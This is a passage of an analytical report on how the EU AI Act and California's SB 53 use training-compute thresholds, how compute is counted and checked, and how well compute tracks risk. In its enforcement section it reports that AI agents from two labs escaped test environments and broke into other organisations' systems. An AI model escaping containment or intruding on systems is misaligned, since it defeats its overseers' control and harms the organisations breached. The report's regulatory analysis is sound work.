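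The size of the training run would support the argument a little. The Commission considers how far a model exceeds the threshold, and 1.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP is less than half of the estimated pre-training compute of Meta's Llama 3 405B, a 2024 model. But if training methods have improved since then, the new model could be much more capable than the comparison suggests, so the benchmark forecasts would probably matter more.

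The company could instead concede the model's capabilities but argue that it still poses no systemic risk. This looks difficult because the Commission does not accept existing or planned safeguards as a reason. A filter that blocks questions about weapons would count towards the duty to mitigate risks, but it would not change the model's classification. The guidelines give no example of an argument that would succeed.

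The company's extra duties continue while the Commission considers the argument, and Article 52 sets no deadline for a reply. Before rejecting the argument, the Commission must send the company a draft decision and let it respond. If the Commission accepts the argument, the extra duties end on the day it informs the company. The company must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially, and the Commission can still designate the model later under Annex XIII.

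If the company does not notify the Commission, the Commission can still designate the model and can fine the company for the failure. The company's remaining option is to reduce the training run to below 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. This avoids the presumption, but the Commission could still designate the model.

### Compute as a use of resources

The Act also treats compute as a use of energy, much as NIST does. Under Annex XI, the technical documentation for a general-purpose model must include the computational resources used in training, the training time and the model's known or estimated energy consumption. If the energy consumption is unknown, the provider may estimate it from the compute used.

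Annex XIII lets the Commission use energy consumption as one indicator of a model's training compute. Authorities can check the two figures against each other only if somebody measured the energy separately. If a provider estimated its electricity use from a count of operations, converting that estimate back into FLOP would only return the original count. The Commission can prescribe calculation methods by delegated act so that authorities can compare and verify the figures.

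The annex does not make clear whether "energy consumption of the model" covers only training or also the electricity used when people run it, and it sets no limit. Providers give the documentation to the AI Office and national authorities on request, and the separate list of information for companies that build on a model includes neither compute nor energy. A company buying a recruitment tool therefore could not rely on the Act to get the training compute figure it would need to follow the 2022 proposal to NIST. Providers of open-source models without systemic risk do not have to draw up this documentation.

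When the Commission requests standards under the Act from European standards bodies, Article 40(2) requires it to ask for reporting and documentation processes to improve AI systems' resource performance, such as by reducing the energy that high-risk systems consume over their lifetime. The request must also cover energy-efficient development of general-purpose models. The article sets no maximum for energy use.

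### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office began enforcing the rules for general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). It can demand documents, evaluate models, order corrective measures, have a model taken off the market and impose fines. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The fixed sum is therefore the maximum only for companies with a turnover below €500 million. The unit that evaluates models had only 36 staff a few days before the powers took effect, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026).

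The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55, so the Office must have a working view of which models are in that class. Article 52 requires the Commission to publish a list of these models and keep it up to date. By early December 2026, the Commission did not appear to have published the list, any designation, or any decision on a provider's attempt to rebut the presumption. It may have made decisions without publishing them, but outsiders can't yet tell how much evidence a rebuttal needs.

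The first major cases concern safety incidents. In the summer of 2026, AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic got out of test environments and broke into other organisations' systems, including those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the AI Office asked both companies how they contain and test their models, after finding that the documents they had volunteered were insufficient. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that formal investigations could open in December or January, but that the Commission has so far "only sent requests for information" and is assessing the replies.

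### Models kept in-house

Those cases have made it urgent to settle the older legal question of whether the Act covers unreleased models. A model passes the compute threshold during training, but the Act applies to providers that place models on the EU market. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) points out that, according to OpenAI's own technical report, an "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role in the Hugging Face break-in. If the Act does not cover such models, a company could train one with ten times the threshold amount of compute and face no obligations until it released the model.

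The case for leaving them out rests mainly on Article 2, which excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, as well as models that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research. Some lawyers told reporters that this puts the summer's tests outside the AI Office's authority. According to the law firm Weil's *Are you a GPAI model provider*, the Act also usually does not cover a model that a company uses only internally, provided the model is not essential to a product or service and does not affect people's rights.

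In *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), the European Commission reads the exception more narrowly, adding a third condition that the model does not have systemic risk. A provider that builds its own model into its own system and puts that system into service has placed the model on the market, and if the model is above the threshold, this applies even when the use is internal. The Act's definition of "putting into service" includes a company's own use within the EU. A laboratory whose staff in Paris work with an unreleased model might therefore come under the Act, while one that keeps the model in California has a better argument that it does not.

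*Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025), a memorandum for the safety organisation Apollo Research, sets out four readings of Article 2 that would bring internally deployed models under the Act. It treats the research exception as the most complex objection. Another argument for coverage is that the Commission interprets a model's lifecycle broadly, counting everything a provider develops from one large pre-training run as the same model. By this argument, an internal version of a model already on sale would be covered, but a model from a new run would not.

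The research exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions, which the Act defines as a planned exercise to gather data on a system's intended purpose. The agents did reach the real world, but an escape does not fit that definition well.

The Commission's position seems stronger for models that employees use in their daily work than for models still being tested. However, it relies heavily on a recital, which explains the law but has no binding force of its own. The dispute will probably last until the Court of Justice rules.

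### The objection from technological neutrality

*The AI Act and Technological Neutrality* (Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche, 2025) argues that the Act's compute thresholds depart from technological neutrality, the principle that a law should not favour one technique over another without good reason. Lawmakers originally planned the Act around AI systems and the context of their use. After ChatGPT appeared during the negotiations, they added rules for general-purpose models and used training compute to identify those models. The paper, written for a think tank with support or input from members including Amazon and Microsoft, questions whether a large amount of compute is sufficient or even necessary for a model to be risky. Developers can now get strong results from small, specialised models, or by distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a large one. The paper recommends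 that the AI Office reconsider the thresholds.

The EU AI Act's legal test is capability, and compute only creates a presumption about it. A provider can rebut the presumption if its large model is unremarkable, and the Commission can designate a small model that is unusually capable. This is a good answer to the objection that the Act defines risk by compute.

In practice, a provider whose model exceeds the compute threshold must comply with the systemic-risk obligations while it argues that the model does not pose systemic risk. The Commission weighs the model's training compute as part of the evidence. Providers below the threshold do not have these obligations unless the Commission identifies their models, and a unit of 36 people can examine only a limited number. Two companies with equally capable models can therefore face quite different burdens because one used more compute.

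## How is a model's training compute counted?

Developers estimate a model's training compute either from the size of the model and its training data or from the number of chips and how long they ran. The two estimates usually agree to within a factor of two. The choice of which work to include can change the total by more than that, and the EU and California have different rules about what to include.

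### Estimating from the model

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In the forward pass, when the model makes its prediction, it uses each parameter about once per token. It multiplies a number by the parameter and adds the result to a running sum, so the forward pass takes about two operations per parameter per token.

In training, a backward pass follows, in which the algorithm works out how to change the weights. This takes about four operations per parameter, because the algorithm has to calculate how the error depends on each weight and also how it depends on the signal that reached that weight. Together, the two passes take about six operations per parameter per token:

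training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Training a model with 200 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 6 × (2 × 10<sup>11</sup>) × (1.5 × 10<sup>13</sup>) = 1.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. Tokens count each time they are used in training. In one of the European Commission's examples, a developer trained a model with 164 passes over 61 billion tokens, which counts as about 10 trillion tokens.

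Only active parameters, the ones a model uses to process a given token, count toward training compute. A mixture-of-experts model contains many subnetworks and sends each token through a few of them. If such a model had a trillion parameters but used 200 billion for each token, its training compute would still be 1.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. Entering the full trillion would make the figure five times too high. The Commission's guidelines use the total number of parameters in this formula, but they offer the formula only for dense models, which use every parameter for every token.

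The formula leaves out some work, mainly in attention, the step in which a model relates tokens to one another. *Training Compute Thresholds*, the study for the Joint Research Centre, compares the formula with a more detailed calculation for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. The formula gives 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP and the detailed calculation gives 4.06 × 10<sup>25</sup>, a difference of about 6%. Meta trained that model mostly on passages of about 8,000 tokens. The error would be larger for a model trained mainly on very long documents, because attention takes more compute per token as the text gets longer.

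### Estimating from the hardware

The other method multiplies the capacity of the chips by the time they were in use:

training compute = chips × peak operations per second × utilisation × seconds

Utilisation is the speed the chips achieve as a share of their theoretical top speed. It falls below 100% because chips often wait for data from memory or for another calculation to finish. Erben and colleagues give a typical range of 20% to 60% for language models.

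Suppose the developer of the same model used 20,000 chips, each with a peak of 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second, for 30 days at 40% utilisation. Thirty days is 2,592,000 seconds, so the total is about 2.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, or 15% more than the first estimate.

Attention could account for part of the gap, as could work that the chips did without advancing the training, such as repeating steps after a crash. Developers also often discard intermediate results to save memory and calculate them again later, and the Commission lets them leave this recomputation out. The 40% utilisation figure might also be a little too high, since 35% would make the two estimates agree. Without good utilisation records, the hardware method gives only a rough estimate. For these chips, the range of 20% to 60% gives anything from 1.0 × 10<sup>25</sup> to 3.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP.

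The number format also affects the count, because chips can typically do twice as many operations per second with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit numbers. A developer who trains in 8-bit but uses the 16-bit speed in the calculation gets half the correct total. The Commission tells providers to count all operations equally, whatever their precision. This seems reasonable for a measure meant to track capability, because a model trained with 32-bit operations performs only marginally better than one trained with the same number of 16-bit operations, according to Erben and colleagues.

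They also suggest that the 6 in the formula could fall to 0.16 for BitNet, an experimental design that replaces most multiplications with additions. But they calculated that figure from the energy saved. The additions still count as operations under the Commission's rule, so the reduction looks far too large.

### The margin of error

Erben and colleagues compared both methods for 23 models and found that the estimates differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. They recommended that providers report both estimates and that regulators use their geometric mean, which would be 1.9 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP for the model above. The Commission instead lets providers choose any method, as long as they judge the result accurate to within 30% of the reported figure and document their assumptions.

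For a reported 1.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, the margin runs from about 1.3 × 10<sup>25</sup> to 2.3 × 10<sup>25</sup>. This whole range, which includes the hardware estimate, is above the AI Act's threshold of 10<sup>25</sup>, so the choice of method would not affect whether the model exceeds it. The choice could affect the result for reported figures between roughly 7.7 × 10<sup>24</sup> and 1.4 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. A company with an honest estimate of 9.5 × 10<sup>24</sup> would not yet have to notify the Commission, although the true total could be as high as 1.2 × 10<sup>25</sup>. A company that deliberately picked the lowest plausible utilisation would break the guidelines' requirement to use its best judgement, but this would be hard to prove.

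### What goes into the total

The AI Act's threshold applies to "cumulative" compute. According to the Act's preamble, this covers activities intended to improve the model's capabilities before deployment, including pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. Synthetic data is training material produced by another model or an earlier version of the same one. For models without systemic risk, the Commission counts only the computation that directly updates the weights.

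California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Its one-sentence counting rule, reproduced on the California Department of Technology's website, requires developers to include the original training run and any later "fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications".

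| Work | EU guidelines, for the 10<sup>25</sup> threshold | SB 53, for the 10<sup>26</sup> threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Counts | Counts |
| Reinforcement learning | Updates to the weights count, and the model's own attempts probably do too; training a separate reward model does not | Counts, with no further detail |
| Synthetic data | Generating private data counts, including rejected samples; generating public data does not | Not mentioned |
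| Discarded runs | Do not count if they only taught the staff something | Not mentioned |
| Merged models | The training behind all the combined weights counts | Not mentioned, though merging could be a "material modification" |
| Distillation | Training the larger "teacher" model does not count | Not mentioned |

SB 53 counts both integer and floating-point operations, so a developer could not lower its count by training with whole numbers. The AI Act refers only to floating-point operations, which makes it less clear whether integer training counts in the EU.

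Including the compute used to generate training data can raise the total considerably. If a provider generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, the Commission wants the compute for all 100 counted. Suppose a model writes ten equally long attempts at a problem and then trains on one. Writing a token takes two operations per parameter and training on it takes six, so writing the attempts takes 20 units of compute and the training takes 6. Counting only the weight updates would miss more than three quarters of the compute. The imbalance was much greater in AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. By Erben and colleagues' figures, choosing each move took about 540 times as much compute as training on it.

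The Commission departed from its outside experts on some points. Erben and colleagues would leave out the compute used to generate reusable synthetic data, partly because one dataset can serve many models. If ten models of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP each were combined into one mixture-of-experts model, they recommended counting only the largest, though they admitted that developers could hide compute this way. Under the Commission's rule on combined weights, the total would be 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP.

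The Commission seems to have changed its position on distillation. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) write in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* that its draft guidelines counted the teacher model's compute. The final guidelines exclude it.

A made-up budget for a small model shows how much depends on these choices:

| Work | FLOP |
|---|---|
| Pre-training | 8 × 10<sup>24</sup> |
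| Weight updates in fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | 1 × 10<sup>24</sup> |
| Generating private synthetic data | 1.5 × 10<sup>24</sup> |
| Discarded experiments | 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> |
| Training the teacher model | 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> |

The weight updates take 9 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, which is below the AI Act's threshold. Adding the compute for synthetic data, as the Commission requires, brings the total to 1.05 × 10<sup>25</sup>, just above the threshold. Counting everything gives 3.35 × 10<sup>25</sup>. The largest total is almost four times the smallest, a much larger gap than the usual one between the two methods of estimation.

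Sources also disagree about whether to count compute used for safety work. Casper and colleagues would exempt activities that only reduce risks to society, such as training a model to refuse criminal requests, so that developers have no reason to do less of them. Erben and colleagues advise against using a technique's purpose to decide whether its compute counts, because safety training can also make a model more capable. The Commission excludes testing, including adversarial testing, but has no general exemption for safety training.

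### When another company modifies the model

Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies a model someone else trained becomes the provider of the modified model if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. For the model with 1.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, the limit is 6 × 10<sup>24</sup>, which is enough to train it on another 5 trillion tokens. If the original model has systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified one does too, and the new provider must notify the Commission.

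Few modifications come near that limit, as the Commission acknowledges. For example, the research institute AllenAI made its Tülu 405B model from Llama 3.1 405B. Erben and colleagues estimate that one stage of that work, which trained the model to give answers that people prefer, took about 5 × 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP. The limit, a third of Llama's training compute, is about 1.3 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, some 25,000 times as much.

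If the company does not know the original model's training compute and cannot estimate it, the limit is a third of the relevant threshold. That is about 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP if the original model has systemic risk, and 3.3 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP if it does not. This substitute can be much stricter than the usual limit, which is a third of the original model's training compute. If a model without systemic risk was trained with 9 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, the usual limit would be 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, but a company that didn't know the training compute would face a limit 90 times lower. The company therefore has a good reason to ask the original provider for the figure.

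The one-third rule also seems to leave a gap just below the systemic-risk threshold. If one company trains a model with 8 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP and an unrelated company adds 2.5 × 10<sup>24</sup>, the resulting model has used 1.05 × 10<sup>25</sup> in total. But neither company would have to notify the Commission, because the original provider stayed below the threshold and the second company used less than a third. The Commission calls the rule "indicative", so it could still treat the second company as a provider.

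SB 53 has no equivalent of the one-third rule. Its definition adds the compute used for later modifications to that of the original training run. It does not make clear whether a company that lightly fine-tunes somebody else's 1.2 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP model has a frontier model of its own, or whether only the company that did the original training has one.

### Who can check the total

Developers have the best records of training compute. Outsiders can sometimes estimate it from published details, but developers often do not publish enough. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) reports training compute for only 44 of the 70 notable base models released in 2023. It also counts a model and its post-trained versions as one model, so its numbers are not directly comparable with a legal count of separate models.

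Cloud companies rent out many of the chips used for training, and they keep usage records for billing. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) proposes that cloud companies use these records for "compute accounting". A customer's total use is an upper limit on the compute of any single training run with that company. If a customer has used 8 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, it cannot have trained a model there with more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. If it has used 3 × 10<sup>25</sup>, the company cannot tell from the total alone whether the customer trained one large model, trained several small ones or mostly answered users' questions.

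This check has other weaknesses. A developer can spread its work over several cloud companies, and some developers own their data centres or belong to the same group as their cloud company. Erben and colleagues add that about three quarters of data centres are outside Europe, so the EU would need other governments' help or the developers' consent. They suggest that developers could voluntarily ask their cloud companies for the data to prove compliance.

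A regulator can also compare the two standard estimates. Erben and colleagues would treat a mismatch of more than tenfold as evidence of non-compliance. That test is too loose to protect the threshold, because a developer could report 9 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP for a run of 1.8 × 10<sup>25</sup>, an error of only a factor of two. The comparison can also be circular, because engineers often calculate utilisation by dividing the number of tokens processed per second by the chips' theoretical maximum. An estimate that uses this figure is the parameter formula in another form, so the two will agree even if the developer has understated the number of tokens. For an independent check, the regulator would need measurements from the chips themselves or separately metered electricity use.

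*The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can evaluate models even before their release. With access to the weights, its staff could count the parameters, but they would still need the developer's records for the number of training tokens, which the weights do not contain. Whistleblowers could help expose false records, and the AI Act extends the EU's existing whistleblower protections to them. Researchers have also proposed chips that log their own activity for inspectors, but Erben and colleagues considered the technology unready in 2025.

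### Staying below the threshold

A developer can also keep its reported total low without falsifying anything, most clearly through distillation. A company could train a teacher model with 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, keep it in-house and sell a smaller model trained on its outputs. Under the EU guidelines, the teacher's training does not count towards the smaller model's total, and whether the Act covers the unreleased teacher is disputed. Casper and colleagues cite DeepSeek-V3, whose widely quoted budget of $6 million left out the cost of training DeepSeek-R1, one of its teachers.

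Publishing data or a model can also remove the compute used to make it from the count. The Commission excludes compute used to generate public synthetic data because providers may be unable to tell such data apart from other public data. A developer could therefore publish its own synthetic data and subtract the compute used to generate it, though competitors could then use the data too. Casper and colleagues describe a similar loophole under rules that exempt free, open models, in which a developer releases a half-trained model and then continues training it as if it were someone else's. They suggest still counting anything the developer released within about six months before the project began. This loophole should not work in the EU, because the Commission counts the training behind any existing weights a provider builds on.

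Dividing the work between companies to stay under a threshold is harder if they cooperate openly. The Commission treats work done on a provider's behalf as the provider's own, and Casper and colleagues would count formal partners as one developer. Unrelated companies could still each add a little less than a third to an open model's training compute, one after another. The Commission's guidelines do not explain how to add up these contributions.

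Relabelling is probably the hardest to detect. Experiments do not count if they only produce lessons for the staff, but they do if their weights or private data end up in the finished model. An outsider who sees only a data centre's total use cannot tell the two kinds apart. Casper and colleagues therefore want developers to file itemised reports that list each activity, its compute and the reason for any exemption, which auditors could check. They accept that the reports would add to developers' work and could expose sensitive information. They also propose a separate threshold for cost, because a developer that buys answers from another company's model knows what it paid but may not know how much compute went into them.

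Developers can also shift computation from training to inference, when the model is used. *Beyond Training* (2026) lists this as one way to build a highly capable model below a threshold, along with fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models and expanding them. None of the compute thresholds the paper reviews count inference compute.

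## How well does training compute indicate risk?

Training compute indicates risk because more compute tends to make a model more capable, and a more capable model can do more harm. The evidence that compute increases capability is good for models of the same period that differ greatly in compute, but weak when the differences are small. Any fixed compute threshold also becomes less informative as training methods improve. Whether greater capability leads to more harm depends on the kind of harm, who uses the model, and what they use it for. The researcher who asked NIST in 2022 to recommend compute as a measure of misuse risk relied on both of these relationships.

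### The case for compute

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) starts from the scaling laws described earlier, which link compute to loss and, less regularly, to capability. Greater capability raises risk in two ways. Many abilities, such as finding flaws in software, can be used for both good and bad purposes. People also use capable models more widely and rely on them more heavily, so a failure does more harm.

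Training compute also has practical advantages as a criterion. Developers can estimate it before training starts, and outsiders can check it. Using more compute costs more, so a threshold exempts small developers. A threshold is also fairly hard to evade, because a developer who cuts compute while keeping the same architecture and algorithm usually gets a weaker model. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* makes a similar case.

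Heim and Koessler accept that other measures track risk better, including tests of a model's abilities, direct estimates of risk, and effective compute, which adjusts training compute for gains in algorithmic efficiency. But they object that these are much harder to measure. The Toronto company in the earlier example could report its planned compute on 4 January, when it had no model to test and no users to count. Much of the case for compute is therefore that it can be measured early and easily, and this advantage remains even if its correlation with risk is fairly loose.

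### Hooker's objections

The best-known critique is Sara Hooker's 2024 essay *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*. Hooker, who then led the research lab of the AI company Cohere, argues that the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changing quickly, and that the thresholds governments had adopted would probably fail to reduce risk.

One of her objections is that small new models often beat large old ones. Llama 3 8B, which Meta released in 2024 with 8 billion parameters, outperforms Falcon 180B, a 2023 model with 180 billion. The example is less damaging when measured in compute. Falcon's developers used about 3.5 trillion training tokens and Meta used about 15 trillion, so the formula of six operations per parameter per token gives 3.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP for Falcon and 7.2 × 10<sup>23</sup> for Llama. Llama has less than a twentieth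 of Falcon's parameters but took about a fifth of its compute. Still, the weaker model used about five times more compute than a stronger one released within a year, which is a large discrepancy for a measure that is supposed to rank models.

Hooker also objects that nobody can reliably predict which abilities will appear at which scale. Scaling laws forecast a model's average prediction error, but not the point at which it becomes able to help with a cyberattack. *Training Compute Thresholds* largely concedes this, calling compute a crude proxy for capability and an even cruder one for large-scale harm. It replies that a threshold for selecting models to examine does not need to mark exactly where they become dangerous. This justifies using a threshold to select models, but not treating 10<sup>25</sup> or 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP as the level at which models become dangerous.

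Her third objection is that thresholds will soon be obsolete. Heim and Koessler expect efficiency gains to weaken a fixed threshold gradually, giving regulators time to update it. They also criticize the essay for lacking nuance about what existing laws use thresholds for. Whether a legislature could update a threshold in time depends on how fast efficiency improves, which researchers have since measured.

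### How quickly the required compute falls

To measure progress over several years, researchers need to compare models that never took the same tests, since developers stop using a benchmark once most models score near 100%. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, solved this by placing models and benchmarks on one scale. They assumed that

score = σ(α × (C − D))

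where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability, and σ is an S-shaped function that keeps the result between 0 and 100%. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. The team, from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, fitted the equation to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Training compute is not one of the inputs, so the method does not build in any relationship between compute and capability.

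Ho and colleagues estimate that the best models gained 0.55 units of capability a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67), about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-4.5 (2.09) and GPT-5 on its high reasoning setting (2.65). They also estimate that algorithms improved enough each year for a developer to match the previous year's capability with about a sixth of the compute.

At that rate, the compute needed for a capability that first took 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP is, after t years,

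10<sup>26</sup> ÷ 6<sup>t</sup>

This reaches 10<sup>25</sup> when 6<sup>t</sup> = 10, so t = log 10 ÷ log 6 ≈ 1.29 years, or a little over 15 months. The table shows how the requirement falls at sixfold a year and at half that rate.

| Time since the capability first took 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP | Compute needed at sixfold a year | Compute needed at threefold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.7 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 3.3 × 10<sup>25</sup> |
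| 2 years | 2.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 1.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> |
| 3 years | 4.6 × 10<sup>23</sup> | 3.7 × 10<sup>24</sup> |

A capability that only developers above California's threshold could reach would therefore be available below the EU's threshold in a little over one year at the faster rate, or just over two years at the slower rate. Although this change is mathematically gradual, it is quick compared with legislation. The AI Act took more than three years from proposal to adoption.

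The sixfold figure is an average over many abilities, and the compute needed for a dangerous one could fall faster or slower. Ho and colleagues found, for example, that some Claude models did better at coding than their overall capability predicted and worse on a benchmark that combines text with images. The estimate also applies to developers with the best methods, so a company without access to unpublished techniques would need longer.

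Some gains may not carry over to small training runs. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives a hypothetical example in which a mixture-of-experts design improves efficiency only 1.1-fold at 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP but fourfold at 10<sup>25</sup>. This dependence on scale makes the three-year figures in the table less reliable, but it matters little for the step from 10<sup>26</sup> to 10<sup>25</sup>, because both are close to the scale of leading developers' training runs.

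### Anthropic's disclosure

In December 2026 Anthropic gave outsiders a rare chance to check these estimates. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), by the company's chief science officer, disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year took less than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP to train, and in many cases considerably less. Some of those models had advanced the frontier. The fullest account of the post's data is *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. It reports that Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in capability to better algorithms and thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without any single training run above 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP.

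The word "most" allows for exceptions. In the forum thread *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) notes that Anthropic's totals include reinforcement learning, so the company did not get below 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP by leaving out post-training. Vladimir Nesov replies that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, could still have used more than that, and suggests 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP as a possible figure for the first Fable 5. Anthropic has not published a total for each model.

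The disclosure therefore weakens mainly the case for the 10<sup>26</sup> threshold, because it shows that a model can be among the best in the world and fall below it. "Considerably less" than 10<sup>26</sup> could still mean 3 × 10<sup>25</sup>, which is above the EU's threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, and the statement doesn't show that any frontier model was trained with less than that. If the compute needed to match a given model falls sixfold a year, though, a developer could match a 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> model with less than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP after about seven months.

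The claim that outsiders can verify compute is also weaker when they have only public information. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, guessed from Anthropic's total chip supply that training Mythos took about 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, which reports that guess, found no reliable estimates for recent models. According to Anthropic, outsiders have usually guessed too high. A company uses its chips for much besides training its next release, so its total supply is a poor guide to the compute used in any one run.

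People in the industry may also have overestimated how much training compute future models would use. In a 2025 note quoted by the programmer and blogger Simon Willison, Anthropic told the business academic Ethan Mollick that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP model but that future models would be much bigger. By late 2026 the company had far more capable models, most of them still below 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP.

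Kaplan nevertheless calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research. Developers use it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. A company's total compute may well remain a good guide to how fast it can advance, even as the total for each model becomes a poorer guide to what that model can do.

### Loss and capability scores

Kaplan was replying to *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), which proposed measuring progress by loss. The paper, published two weeks earlier, gave the losses of OpenAI's models and suggested that developers agree on limits based partly on perplexity, another way of expressing loss. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, thinks most of what modern models can do comes from predicting huge amounts of data.

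If that were the whole story, models with equal loss should be about equally capable. Kaplan compared the losses with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which uses the same method as Ho and colleagues with a different scale. 机器之心 gives these figures:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
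| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

OpenAI and Anthropic measure loss on different data, so losses can only be compared within one company. OpenAI's o3 scores 22 points above GPT-4o with almost the same loss. By comparison, Anthropic's models gained 9.5 points between Fable 5 and Fable 5.2. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that much of the difference between GPT-4o and o3 came from reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four OpenAI models but scores 12 points below o3, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first. In *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, Faisal (2026) quotes Kaplan's conclusion that loss tends to set a floor under a model's capabilities but not a ceiling.

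This comparison is about loss, so it does not by itself count against compute thresholds. The EU and California both count at least some of the compute used in reinforcement learning, but this may add little to the total. If reinforcement learning made up a fifth of a model's total compute, as Erben and colleagues estimate for DeepSeek-R1's post-training, the total would be only a quarter higher than for pre-training alone. A threshold designed to detect tenfold differences would not capture that increase.

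In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler recommend counting only pre-training compute, because scaling laws describe pre-training and fine-tuning usually adds only about 1% to the total. But they also cite estimates that improvements made after pre-training can be worth as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. Counting only pre-training misses those gains, and including fine-tuning would usually change the total too little to reflect them. Their recommendation made more sense in 2024 than it does now that developers use much more compute for reinforcement learning.

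The relationship between loss and capability has also changed over time, so an estimate of it made in 2023 would have needed revising twice in three years. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on Epoch's index began rising 90% faster in April 2024, roughly when developers turned to reinforcement learning and to models that reason step by step. The decline in OpenAI's loss did not speed up until 2026. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate for the evaluation organisation METR that the logarithm of perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. According to 机器之心, capability scores did not accelerate to the same degree.

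Over longer periods, loss does fall as capability rises. The loss of Anthropic's models fell from 0.313 for the first Claude, in March 2023, to 0.237 for Fable 5.2, which is clearly more capable. Kaplan considers loss a much better reflection of capability than total training compute.

Loss also has drawbacks as a regulatory measure. Developers can measure a model's final pretraining loss only after pretraining it, and they can easily make the figure look worse. Kaplan's examples include changing how the learning rate declines late in training, which need not harm the finished product. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) supports limits on perplexity alongside other measures but also describes it as gameable. Compute is less accurate than loss, but developers know it earlier and cannot lower it as easily.

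### Computation after training

A model's training compute is fixed once training ends, but what the model can do still depends on how much compute it uses when it runs. *More compute, more capability* describes experiments in which the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave agents different token budgets and recorded how their success rates changed. Agents are models that carry out tasks over many steps. An agent can use a bigger budget for one long attempt, with time to find and fix its mistakes, or for several shorter ones.

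On the institute's cybersecurity tasks, success rose steadily with the token budget. About 8% of the tasks took agents at least 10 million tokens to solve, and some took 50 million. Raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved results on two sets of software engineering tasks by about 25%. Models completed one simulated network attack, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, only when the researchers allowed at least 30 million tokens.

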